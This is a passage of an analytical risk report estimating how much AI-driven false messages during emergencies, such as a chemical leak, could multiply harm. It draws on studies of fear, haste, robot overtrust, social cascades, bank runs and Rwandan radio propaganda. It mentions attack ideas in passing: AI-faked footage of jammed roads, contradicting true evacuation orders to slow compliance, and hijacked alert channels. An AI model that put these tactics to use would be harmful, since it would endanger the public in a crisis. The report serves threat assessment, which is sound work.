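These numbers are probably too high, because the 0.29 combines effects on behaviour with effects on attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than people who saw one without it. One null result doesn't cancel the larger average, but it is a reason to treat the table as an upper estimate.

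A bigger problem is that in fear appeal studies, the message itself causes the fear. After an explosion, people are already afraid before they see a message, and we want to know whether their fear makes them respond to it more. The fear appeal studies seldom test this. Only 71 of the 248 measured how afraid people were, usually just to check that the message had frightened them. The average therefore describes how well frightening messages work, rather than how people who are already afraid respond to messages in general.

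More fear may also add little, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found only partial support for the idea that very frightening messages work better than moderately frightening ones. They found no support for the older theory that too much fear makes people disengage, and no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

They also found that fear appeals worked better when they described the danger as severe and likely to affect the reader, when they assured people that they could take the recommended action and that it would help, and when they asked for something people do once. A warning to evacuate, true or false, usually has all of these features. In one of the pooled studies, from 1966, the effect on behaviour rose from 0.36 to 1.71 standard deviations as the message gave more assurance about the recommended action. But in a 2009 study, the effect was slightly smaller with the assurance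 (0.52) than without it (0.59).

Fear alone may not determine what people do, so the content of a message matters. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of experiments on drivers, cites the psychologists Schwarz and Clore, who argue that knowing someone is afraid doesn't tell us whether they will sell shares, check the forecast or run away. If they are right, a frightened person wants to do something, and a message that names a particular action may determine which action they take. An official instruction may do the same, so a lot depends on which message arrives first.

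Fear probably increases reach too. In the vaccination review, fear appeals generally made people search for more information and pass the message on. Someone who has just heard an explosion presumably has a stronger reason to do both than someone reading about vaccines.

The research closest to this question is *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012), which reports eight experiments on how anxiety affects people's use of advice. Anxious people were more likely to seek advice and rely on it than people in a neutral mood, and other unpleasant emotions did not have the same general effect. Anxiety made people less confident in their own judgement, which explained why they relied on advice more. Anxious people also failed to tell good advice from bad, or advisers with a conflict of interest from those without one.

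If this is right, anxiety raises both r and d, and it helps a liar as much as it helps the fire service. But the first author, Francesca Gino, has faced questions about her data in other work. Many Co-Authors, a project by six of her co-authors, reports that in 2023 Harvard placed her on leave and asked for four articles to be retracted because of concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025).

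None of this shows that the anxiety experiments are flawed, but the Many Co-Authors list attributes five of the eight to Gino and gives "don't know" for the other three. It is reasonable to treat the result as a hypothesis and give it no weight in an estimate of M until someone repeats the experiments with new data.

### Uncertainty

People who can't work out an answer often look at what others think. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, tested whether a stronger incentive to be accurate changes this. Participants made judgements after hearing people who worked for the researchers give wrong answers on purpose, and some participants had a stronger incentive to be accurate than others. The incentive made people less likely to follow the wrong answers when the task was easy, but more likely to follow them when it was hard. A second experiment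 found the same thing.

The experiment suggests that caring about the right answer helps only people who are able to find it, so people whose lives are at stake will not necessarily be careful about rumours. Residents can't tell by looking outside which way a gas cloud will drift in the next hour, so those who badly want to be right may lean more on what others say. A claim they can check by looking outside, such as a fire on their own street, is more like the experiment's easy task.

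So uncertainty probably raises d for some false messages and lowers it for others, depending on how easy the claim is to check. It also raises r, because people who don't know what is happening search for information and settle for whatever they find.

The experiment is very different from a real emergency. The confederates supported the same wrong answer, whereas a resident will hear conflicting reports, and some people may respond by staying where they are. Giving a wrong answer in a laboratory is also much easier than leaving home. Finally, the participants were responding to other people in the study. An attacker can use AI to make it look as if hundreds of people agree, but hundreds of unfamiliar accounts may have less influence than a few people in the same room, or than one neighbour.

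### Time pressure

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, ran the most direct test of time pressure. They recruited 1,635 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. In the main experiment, 1,012 of them judged whether 16 political headlines from social media, half of them false, were accurate. One group had no time limit. The other had to judge each headline within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots, then saw the same headline again and answered without a time limit.

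People believed more of the false headlines when they hurried, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. Their belief in the true ones changed much less. In the researchers' model, the coefficient for a considered answer compared with a hurried one was −0.38 on the log-odds scale. If we read this as the effect on false headlines, which fits the pattern they describe, hurrying made the odds of believing a false headline about 1.5 times as high. So if a quarter of people would believe a false headline after thinking about it, about a third would believe it in a hurry. For true headlines, another coefficient of 0.36 cancels nearly all of the difference.

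An odds ratio of 1.5 adds at most about 10 people in every hundred, whatever the starting level. An assessor can use this limit to adjust a result from calm volunteers roughly for haste. Adding the 11 points from the fear table to that adjustment would be wrong, because frightened people are often also hurried, and nobody in either set of studies measured fear and haste together.

This limit applies only to the kind of haste the researchers created. Participants had seven seconds, the average time needed to read a headline, so they had almost no time to think, while a resident near a leaking tank usually has several minutes. But the resident may be gathering children and looking for car keys, which is more distracting than remembering five dots. Participants did not have to act on their answers, so the result concerns only belief, and the assessor still needs a value for c.

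In a preliminary test with 623 of the participants and politically neutral headlines, people who first answered in a hurry were still somewhat worse at telling true from false after thinking again than people who were never hurried. A little over a third of the gap remained. People seem to stick partly to a quick first judgement even with unlimited time to change it. With political headlines, this happened only when the headline went against the reader's politics. A rumour about a gas leak is more like the neutral headlines, so an official denial might undo only part of the first impression.

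Time pressure, however, reduces a message's reach. Bago and colleagues had to exclude from their comparison the 4.1 percent of answers that missed the seven-second deadline. In a real emergency, someone who doesn't finish a message has not really received it, and this will happen more often with longer messages.

### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) comes closer than any of these studies to testing machine guidance in an emergency. Volunteers followed a robot to a conference room. It was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and steered by a hidden researcher. For half of the volunteers in the main experiment, it guided them badly on the way. The volunteers then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed, while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and a fire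 alarm went off. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had watched it fail a few minutes earlier. The researchers then tried more obvious failures on another 16 people. R&D World, a technology magazine, reports that across all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for instructions and 3 left by the marked exit. The 5 who did not follow it must therefore all have been among the last 16. In some of these trials the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most people still did not go back the way they had come.

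The sample was very small. Even if everyone in a group of 26 does the same thing, the true share in the population could be as low as about 89 percent. For the 13 who had seen the robot fail, it could be as low as about 79 percent. Most of the volunteers were college students, in a building with researchers who had told them to follow this robot. Some may have guessed that the smoke was part of the study, or trusted that a university would not send them somewhere dangerous.

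The result also doesn't measure how much the robot changed people's behaviour, since the published descriptions mention no group that met the smoke without a robot. The missing group matters less than usual here. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* notes that people in emergencies sometimes ignore nearby exits and head for the entrance they know. Without the robot, many of the volunteers would probably have left through the door they came in by, so the robot's effect on their route was probably large.

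A related experiment had a different result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) put people from Mechanical Turk in a virtual maze resembling an office building and gave them a reason to hurry, either a cash bonus or the risk of not surviving. Before each of two rounds, people chose whether to use a robot guide. Among people the robot guided badly in the first round, the share who reported trusting it fell by 53 percent. People's reports of trust closely matched their decisions to use the robot.

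Georgia Tech's researchers suggest that people treated the robot in the smoke as an authority figure because the emergency felt real. If so, calm online studies underestimate how much people rely on a machine in a crisis, as those who expect a large M believe. But the two experiments also differed in how people came to use the robot. People in the maze had just answered a question about whether they trusted the robot, and then had to choose whether to use it. The volunteers in the smoke opened a door and found the robot already pointing the way. Being asked to think about trust may protect people as much as being calm does.

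People can also take a long time to notice that a robot is failing. In pilot tests of the maze, some people spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was.

For an estimate of M, the robot study shows that a machine can direct people in an apparent emergency without making any argument, but it can't show how many people would obey a text message from an unknown sender. The robot was physically there, with an official-looking label, when people had to choose a route. A false message in a city would come close to these conditions only if it arrived through a channel that people already treat as official, like the hijacked civil defence system in Brazil.

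### Checking before acting

People rarely act on a warning as soon as they get it. The disaster researchers Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry describe the steps in between in their Protective Action Decision Model. People start from what they can see or smell, what others are doing, and any warnings, which they have to receive, notice and understand. They then form a view of the danger, of what they could do about it, and of whoever is giving the information. Next they consider whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what the options are, which is best, and whether they have to act now. Someone who can't answer one of these questions will usually look for more information before acting.

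In a crisis, people phone relatives, look out of the window, turn on the news or ask the neighbours. Disaster researchers call this search for information milling. It is unlike the common picture of a panicking crowd. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) similarly describes evacuees as tending to form and follow calm, orderly crowds.

The model is the best argument, for those who expect M to stay close to 1, that a crisis does not make people helpless. A false message has to get through every step, and the recipient can dismiss it at any of them. But a true warning has to get through the same steps, so milling delays the response to both.

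An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing of an official denial matters. Suppose half of the people who receive a false message finish checking it and decide within 10 minutes, and half of those still undecided do so in each further 10 minutes. A denial after 10 minutes would reach half of the recipients before they decide, but a denial after 30 minutes would reach only about 13% of them in time.

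Checking also helps only when the source is right. A neighbour who has read the same false post will seem to confirm it. In Graniteville, many households outside the evacuation zone reported receiving a message to leave, so asking next door would often have made things worse. If residents ask a chatbot instead, the check depends on its answer.

The model also implies that a campaign could cause harm without persuading anyone. An attacker could contradict a real evacuation order just enough to make people spend longer checking it. With the invented numbers above, about 13 in every 100 people would still be checking 30 minutes after a true order. If conflicting messages doubled the checking time, about 35 in every 100 would still be checking at that point. Experiments that measure how many people come to believe a false claim would miss this harm, because the people who delay may never believe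 the claim.

### Would a person in a hurry read what an AI writes?

A strong objection to applying the AI persuasion results to frightened or hurried people is that the AI's advantage over expert humans depended on long replies. A typical participant in that experiment read 1,700 words, which takes seven minutes at an ordinary pace of about 240 words a minute. Someone deciding whether to evacuate with their children is unlikely to spend that long reading.

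The objection is convincing for people who have to decide within minutes. For them, AI probably adds little to d, though it could still add to r, for example by answering thousands of questions at once. A frightening tone probably won't give AI an advantage either, since people have written fear appeals for decades. In the DeepMind study, the AI's appeals to fear were associated with less persuasion, though the participants were calm.

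It is less convincing for people who have been told to stay indoors, like the Toledo residents more than a mile from the tank. They may sit at home for hours, worried, with a phone and nothing to do. They could quite plausibly spend seven minutes with a chatbot, and may return to it several times. But the extra time also lets them hear the official advice repeated and notice that the gas hasn't arrived, which could make them doubt the chatbot's claims.

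In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested a robot guide in a simulated emergency with animated characters. People were more likely to follow the robot when it briefly explained its directions, even when the crowd was going another way. This suggests that a message doesn't need 1,700 words to give a reason and affect which route people choose, though the result may not hold on a real street where people can see their neighbours leaving.

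The experiments by Chen, Akbulut, Hackenburg and their colleagues did not test short AI messages on frightened people facing a deadline. Without such a test, the evidence on fear, uncertainty and haste gives an assessor some reason to raise d above its calm-laboratory value for a false message that people can't check, perhaps by around ten people in every hundred. There is no reason to assume that the AI's lead over human persuaders would also grow under those conditions.

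## How one person's action leads others to act

Fear and haste affect how many people a message moves directly. The three views also differ on how neighbours respond when they see those people loading their cars. If the neighbours take no notice, the total effect is the sum of the direct effects and the social multiplier, s, is 1, as Chen and colleagues assumed for votes. If the neighbours follow, and other people follow them, a small direct effect can become a large one. Those who expect M to be well above 1 are relying on this. Counts from past crises include imitation but don't show how much of the total it explains.

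### The multiplier formula

Suppose a false message directly causes x extra people in every hundred to leave town. Suppose also that each person's chance of leaving rises by J percentage points whenever the share of others who leave rises by one point. The first x people then prompt another J × x to go, who prompt J × J × x more, and so on. As long as J is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and together they come to

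x + Jx + J²x + … = x / (1 − J)

so s = 1 / (1 − J). Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002), in *The Social Multiplier*, derived this for large groups in which each person responds to the average behaviour of everyone else. They point out that big multipliers are unlikely unless J is at least about a third, which gives an s of 1.5.

The table shows what happens when a message directly moves 2 in every 100 people to act. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each round takes ten minutes.

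| J | s | Extra people per hundred after all rounds | Extra people per hundred after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

When J is close to 1, a small error in it changes the estimate a lot. A survey couldn't distinguish 0.9 from 0.95, yet the final total is twice as large at 0.95. The error matters much less when there is a deadline, because there isn't time for all the rounds. Raising J from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples the final total but increases the total after an hour by only half. So an assessor needs to know J less precisely for a chlorine leak than for a bank run, where customers can read a rumour and move their money within a minute.

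The formula has no upper limit. With x at 5 and J at 0.9, it predicts 50 extra departures per hundred people, but in Graniteville only 41 per hundred had stayed and could still be persuaded to leave. J can also be negative, if people stay at home because the roads look full. With J at −0.5, a message that directly causes 2 people per hundred to leave produces only about 1.3 extra departures in total.

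Large multipliers also require people to respond to neighbours who are themselves copying others. Glaeser and colleagues show that s is only 1 + J when people respond only to their neighbours' fixed characteristics, such as education. Something similar would hold in an evacuation if residents copied neighbours who had received the message but ignored those who were copying someone else. With J at 0.9, s would then be 1.9 instead of 10.

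### Estimates from dormitories and crime

Glaeser and colleagues estimated s by comparing how strongly a characteristic predicts individuals' behaviour with how strongly it predicts the average behaviour of groups. If it predicts the group average more strongly, people are probably influencing one another.

Glaeser and colleagues' cleanest data come from Dartmouth College, which assigned first-year roommates at random. They estimated an s for joining social groups of 1.4 on dormitory floors of 8 students and 2.2 in whole dormitories of 28. They found only weak influence on academic results. For crime, they estimated an s of 1.7 for American counties, 2.8 for states and 8.2 for the whole country. The national figure would need a J of nearly 0.9. They call the crime figures extremely high and don't necessarily believe that influence is as strong as the figures imply.

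The estimates grow with the size of the group studied, so a value of s means little unless we know whose reactions it includes. A study of one street would miss the reactions of people across town who see the traffic on television.

The crime figures are also less reliable because similar people tend to live near one another, which can bias the estimate either way. Well-educated parents often have well-educated neighbours, so some of the apparent effect of a child's own parents comes from the other children on the street. This inflates the individual relationship and makes s look too small. If areas differ in ways the data don't record, the group relationship is inflated, and s usually looks too large. Random assignment avoids both problems, so the dormitory estimates are more reliable, although students deciding whether to join a club are in a very different position from a family that smells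 gas.

### Two crowds with the same attitudes

The formula treats J as a fixed number. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) instead gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. In his example of a riot, 100 people are in a square, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

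If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference that no survey of attitudes would detect.

Suppose the thresholds are for leaving town. In the crowd with the gap, a false message that persuades one of the two people with threshold 2 to leave at once leads everyone else still in town to leave too. The message adds 99 departures, one of them direct, so s is 99. In the crowd without the gap, the same message adds no departures because everyone leaves anyway.

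A smoother distribution of thresholds can produce the same kind of jump. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the thresholds become more spread out, the number who riot rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

In this model, once a crowd has settled, J is roughly the number of people per hundred whose thresholds lie within the next percentage point, because a small push would set them off. With a standard deviation of 10, about one person in a hundred acts and J is about 0.2, so s is 1.3. With a standard deviation of 12, about four people in a hundred act and J is about 0.7, so s is 3.6. At the jump, J reaches 1 and the formula breaks down. J therefore depends on the town and changes as people leave.

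Granovetter's model also poses a problem for estimates based on past crises. He imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common. By his calculation, 37 percent of these crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14 percent have one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So about half the crowds produce at most one rioter, although all come from the same population. If evacuations work like this, what one town did in one emergency is weak evidence of what it would do in the next.

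Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that outcomes are less fragile when people are a little unpredictable. They simulated crowds of 100 with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's bell curve, at the point where small changes most affect the outcome. With fixed thresholds, a quarter of the crowds acted almost unanimously and the rest barely acted. When each person had a small chance, averaging about 3 percent, of acting too early or failing to act, every crowd reached full participation within 25 steps. Crowds of 1,000 reached it within 10 steps, but crowds of ten remained erratic.

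This makes it less likely that one persuaded person could start a city-wide cascade. It also means that chance would have caused some of the reaction without a campaign, and that part belongs to B. A campaign might still do harm by starting a cascade earlier, before officials have opened extra lanes or denied the rumour. However, Macy and Evtushenko found that when too few people are willing to go first, random behaviour sometimes starts a cascade and sometimes doesn't, so the outcome remains hard to predict.

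Both models are simulations in which everyone knows how many others have acted, and their thresholds were not measured in real people. A resident may see only one street. An attacker could exploit this with AI-made footage of a packed motorway, which would change what people think others are doing without making any claim about the gas. The footage might influence a resident less than a few friends leaving would. Granovetter gives the example of someone who will join a riot once 50 percent of the crowd is rioting, and who sees 48 of 100 people doing so. If 15 of his 20 friends are among the rioters and he gives friends double weight, the share looks to him like 52.5 percent and he joins in.

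### Why people run on a bank they trust

In a bank run, people may act on a rumour they don't believe. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard explanation in 1983.

An invented bank has 100 depositors with £1,000 each and has lent out all their money. The loans will repay it with 10 percent interest at the end of the year, but if the bank has to sell them today, it gets only 70p in the pound. If 17 people withdraw, those who wait end the year with about £1,003 each. If 18 withdraw, those who wait get about £997 and would have done better to withdraw too. After 70 withdrawals the bank has nothing left.

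Calm and panic can therefore both sustain themselves, because depositors do better by waiting when everyone expects calm and by withdrawing when everyone expects a run. A depositor who knows that a rumour is false should still withdraw if she expects 18 others to act on it. A persuasion experiment would ask people whether they believe the rumour, which does not measure this motive, and the British bank survey did not measure it either. Thomas Schelling, whose work Granovetter built on, also counted bank runs among situations with several possible stable outcomes, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*.

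The same logic applies to evacuations, but more weakly. Someone who doubts that the gas cloud is real but expects the roads to jam within half an hour has a reason to leave now. Once the roads are visibly jammed, though, people have a reason to stay, whereas a queue outside a bank only makes waiting riskier.

Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, collapsed in March 2023. Patrick McHenry, who chaired the financial services committee of the House of Representatives, called it "the first Twitter fueled bank run". *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) measures how exposed other regional banks were to Twitter before the run, so the panic itself could not have caused the differences in exposure. In the 2025 revision, banks with high exposure lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run than other banks.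 Twitter exposure also predicted larger deposit outflows at banks that already had the usual weaknesses, which the June 2023 version lists as losses on investments and many deposits above the insurance limit.

The result fits the idea that online talk helps push vulnerable banks into runs. In a 2024 presentation, Cookson and colleagues describe a run as a self-fulfilling prophecy and ask whether social media helps determine if depositors run. But the 4.3 points don't estimate s, because they describe share prices, which investors set, and the abstract doesn't report withdrawals per persuaded depositor. Banks that people tweet about a lot may also have customers who know each other or follow financial news closely, and such customers might have run faster even without Twitter. As with Credit Suisse, the talk also concerned real events, not an invented story.

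The estimate has also changed between versions. In June 2023 the extra loss was 6.6 points for the third of banks with the most exposure. An early abstract of *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* linked negative tweets to immediate falls in share prices, but by 2025 the researchers had found that attention to a bank, especially through widely retweeted posts, amplified the risk, while negative sentiment did not. If that is right, a bank's denial could draw more attention to the rumour, although the researchers did not test denials.

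Records of past runs can't easily show whether they involved a large multiplier or a jump between two stable outcomes. *Non-Market Interactions* (Glaeser and Scheinkman, 2000) concludes that models of the two are empirically indistinguishable. The difference still matters to an assessor, because a small campaign reliably causes moderate extra harm if the multiplier is large. If there are two stable outcomes, most small campaigns do almost nothing and a few cause a disaster, so an average value of M would describe neither result well.

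### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

The strongest field evidence that propaganda spreads beyond its audience comes from Rwanda. In 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi and told listeners that nobody would punish the killers.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated the effect of the radio station RTLM on participation in the Rwandan genocide. A village's reception depended partly on whether a hill stood between it and a transmitter. He compared villages within the same small district and adjusted for altitude and distance from the transmitter, so the remaining differences in reception were close to random. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted in local courts, in 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

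Going from no reception to full reception raised prosecutions by 62 to 69 percent. Good reception in villages within 10 kilometres also raised militia violence in a village, but not the less organised violence by ordinary civilians. Yanagizawa-Drott then estimated how many people would have taken part without the station.

| | Militia violence | Violence by ordinary civilians |
|---|---|---|
| People prosecuted | 77,000 | 433,000 |
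| Share due to the station | 29% | 6.5% |
| Effect within the village's own reception area | About 6,000 people | About 28,000 people |
| Spillover from nearby villages | About 16,000 people | None found |

For the militias, about 22,000 extra participants for every 6,000 directly caused gives an s of a little under 4. For all violence, the station accounted for about 51,000 participants, about 35,000 of them directly, so s is about 1.5. These figures are rough. At the lower end of the study's uncertainty range, the militias' spillover effect is only about a quarter of the central estimate, and their s would be nearer 2. The study also counts any imitation inside a village as a direct effect, which understates s.

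Yanagizawa-Drott checked his results in several ways. Reception of the government station, Radio Rwanda, which broadcast less extreme material, had no detectable effect. A household survey from 1999 and 2000 also showed more deaths where RTLM's signal was better, so the pattern doesn't depend on court data alone. He calculated that errors in his reception map could have produced an apparent spillover coefficient of about 0.16, compared with the 2.04 he found.

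Militia violence also seemed to rise sharply only after radio reception covered a large part of a village, as Granovetter's threshold model would predict. The uncertainty about this pattern is wide, and Yanagizawa-Drott advises caution about it.

The most direct challenge came from Danning (2018), a researcher at FIRE, an American group that campaigns for free speech. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, he objected that radio reception is a poor measure of listening, because reception covered only 10 percent of the median village but people often gathered to listen where the signal was good. His summary for FIRE, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, describes a militia member who listened on the roof of his shop, then climbed down to tell others what he had heard. Danning also removed reception from the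 statistical model and found that the model predicted violence in other villages almost as well without it.

The prediction test could miss a real effect of the station, because leaving out an effect that was small compared with all the other differences between villages hardly harms the predictions. If reception is a noisy measure of listening, the estimated effect would normally be too small. It could be too large only if the measurement errors were related to violence for some other reason.

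Danning also argues that the spillovers are plausible because RTLM sometimes told its listeners where to find particular victims. Militia members may have travelled to nearby villages to kill them, and the courts there would then have prosecuted the killers. In that case, some of the spillover consists of the original listeners acting elsewhere, not extra people whom they influenced, and the true s is lower.

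Interviews with perpetrators suggest that some participants recruited others. The political scientist Scott Straus, whom Yanagizawa-Drott quotes, found that radio encouraged some hardliners, who then recruited other men in their communities, but most of the people he interviewed said radio was not the main reason they joined. Straus argued against the common belief that RTLM was a leading cause of the genocide, according to the abstract in Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide*. His argument is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, in which 90 percent of participation was not due to the station. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) adds that comparisons between villages can't disprove Straus's main claim, that the messages mattered only because violence was already widespread.

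Propaganda may have opposite effects in different places. Danning cites a study which found that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had historically been high, but reduced them where it had been low.

The Rwandan figures are a poor guide to how people would behave after a false gas warning. Listeners had heard months of broadcasts from a station backed by powerful politicians, and Hutus who refused to take part risked being killed. Armed men in vehicles brought in recruits, which is a different process from a family copying its neighbours. Still, together with the dormitory estimates, the Rwandan figures give a reasonable starting range for s of about 1 to 4. A higher value needs some evidence that a town or a bank is already close to a tipping point.

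### Why persuasion trials report the same effect either way

Researchers recruited participants in the AI persuasion experiments from all over a country, and each sat alone at a screen. Participants could not see one another act, so the trials measured x but provided no evidence about J.

Running the same trial in a single town would not solve the problem. Suppose researchers send a message to a random half of the residents, it directly raises each recipient's chance of leaving by 2 points, and J is 0.9. The average direct effect across the town is 1 point, which imitation raises to 10. Recipients become 11 points more likely to leave, and the other residents become 9 points more likely because they see others leaving. The measured effect is the difference between the two groups, 2 points. It would also be 2 points if J were 0, even though the message would then have caused only a tenth as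 many departures.

Researchers also can't estimate J just by observing who leaves together. Two neighbours may leave within minutes of each other because one copied the other, because both heard the same siren, or because they live near each other and have similar incomes and cars. Their departures can therefore be correlated even if J is 0. To separate these explanations, researchers need either something that changes the behaviour of some groups and not others, such as a hill that blocks a radio signal, or an experiment that randomises whole towns.

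## A worked estimate from experiment to damage multiplier

Until researchers run such experiments on emergencies, anyone estimating M must fill the gaps with assumptions. An invented case shows how much the estimate depends on them. A chemical release in a city of 1,000,000 people will kill 100 if the public's reaction does no harm. Officials tell most residents to stay indoors, while a hostile campaign tells them to drive away. The harmful action is leaving by car without needing to.

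### Sourced and assumed inputs

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, r | 0.5% | 5% | 30% | Assumed |
| Laboratory effect, d | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points | Measured for easy actions, assumed to apply to leaving home |
| Surviving share, f | 1% | 14% | 60% | The twelve specialists' lowest, median and highest answers about video adverts |
| Social multiplier, s | 1 | 2 | 5 | Loosely based on dormitories and Rwanda, assumed to apply here |
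| Extra departures, A | 2.5 | 1,400 | 180,000 | N × r × d × f × s |

In the central case, the campaign reaches 50,000 people. If it worked as well as it does in the laboratory, 5,000 of them would leave. Only 14 percent of the laboratory effect carries over, so 700 leave, and each of them prompts one other person to leave. The total is 1,400 people, or about one resident in 700. In the low case only a handful of people leave, and in the high case nearly a fifth of the city does.

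The estimate of reach has the weakest basis. Chen and colleagues got 0.9 percent with paid adverts, which is close to the low figure, but they were counting people who agreed to chat with a bot. No measurement supports 30 percent, and a false alert sent through a hijacked warning system like Brazil's could reach more people than that. The laboratory effects were measured, but for actions unlike packing a car and leaving at night. In the 2026 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI persuaded 6.1 more people in every hundred to direct a small sum to a charity and 19.7 more to sign a petition. These two effects nearly span the range in the table.

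### Why the baseline matters more than the campaign

The harm function is also assumed. The roads can absorb 100,000 departures before the gas arrives, and every 1,000 departures above that number add one death:

h(x) = (x − 100,000) / 1,000 if x is above 100,000, and 0 otherwise

Each departure in the example is one person. The US nuclear regulator assumes two people per car in its traffic models, so 100,000 departures would be about 50,000 cars.

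The table gives M for four baseline reactions. The first two are invented, the third is the 20 percent that American nuclear planners assume, and the fourth is the 59 percent who left the ring outside the evacuation zone in Graniteville.

| People who would leave anyway, B | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| 99,500 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.80 |
| 200,000 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.90 |
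| 590,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

If 60,000 people are leaving anyway, the roads have room for 40,000 more, so the central campaign does no harm. If 99,500 are leaving anyway, the roads have room for only 500 more, and the campaign's other 900 departures add 0.9 deaths, which makes M 1.01. In the high case, the baseline is 60,000 and 240,000 people leave in total. That is 140,000 more than the roads can take, which adds 140 deaths to the original 100.

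Small errors in the baseline or the road capacity can therefore matter more than the whole central campaign. An estimate of 100,000 for a true road capacity of 102,000 would be good by most standards, but its error of 2,000 is larger than the campaign's 1,400 departures.

M is highest when the baseline exactly fills the roads, and it falls after that. With 200,000 people leaving anyway, the high campaign still causes 180 extra deaths, but they are a smaller proportion of the total because the public's own reaction has already caused 100. An assessor who reports only M would rank the campaign as less serious in the city where the roads had already failed, so it is safer to report the extra deaths as well.

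The last row probably overstates how much the public evacuates without being told to. NRC's *Enhancing Guidance for Evacuation Time Estimate Studies* (2020) reports that more than half of the Graniteville respondents outside the zone had been told to evacuate, mostly by automated calls or officials at the door, and argues that these people should not count as shadow evacuees. The objection matters less here than it would in a study of how the public reacts on its own, because cars take up the same space on the road whether or not their drivers were told to leave.

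A campaign can also save lives by accident. Suppose 150,000 people are leaving, 50,000 more than the roads can take, so that 150 will die in total. If a false report of a blocked motorway keeps 10,000 of them safely at home, it prevents 10 deaths and M is 0.93. False warnings to leave can help too. The NRC study notes that if officials later widen an evacuation area, some people in the added part will already have gone. If a rumour had emptied a district and the wind then carried the gas towards it, the rumour would have protected the residents, though the example's harm function would still count them as a burden on the roads.

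### Does harm stay flat and then rise?

The best evidence for the shape of the harm function comes from hospitals. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) used the records of 82,280 patients with heart attacks, strokes, pneumonia and three other dangerous conditions in 83 German hospitals. Crowding had no visible effect on deaths in the first week until 92.5 percent of a department's beds were full. Among the 17 percent of patients who experienced higher occupancy, crowding accounted for about one death in seven.

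Their explanation is that a hospital draws on several reserves as it fills up. Managers call in temporary staff and cancel planned operations, nurses work longer hours, and doctors prioritize the sickest patients. Once these reserves run out, staff cut corners and make more mistakes under stress. Roads have fewer such reserves, although officials can open extra lanes.

Crowding caused one death in seven, which means it raised deaths by about 17 percent. If a false message sent enough worried people to hospital to push every ward past its limit, and all 100 victims in the example were dying in those wards, the same effect would add about 17 deaths. That is serious, but far fewer than the 140 in the high case.

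Other studies put the bend in a different place or don't look for one. *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland* found that 81.5 percent of patients survived for 40 days when half of the intensive care beds were full, 81.0 percent at 70 percent occupancy and 78.2 percent at 80 percent. The position of this bend depends on which beds are counted, because 70 percent of all available beds was equivalent to about 85 percent of the certified ones. Niggli's *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* reports a University of Basel finding that smaller hospitals reach their limit much earlier. *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk*, a study of English intensive care, fitted a straight line, with the risk of death rising 31 percent for each doubling of the pre-pandemic load. A straight line can't show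 a bend, so this result doesn't contradict the others.

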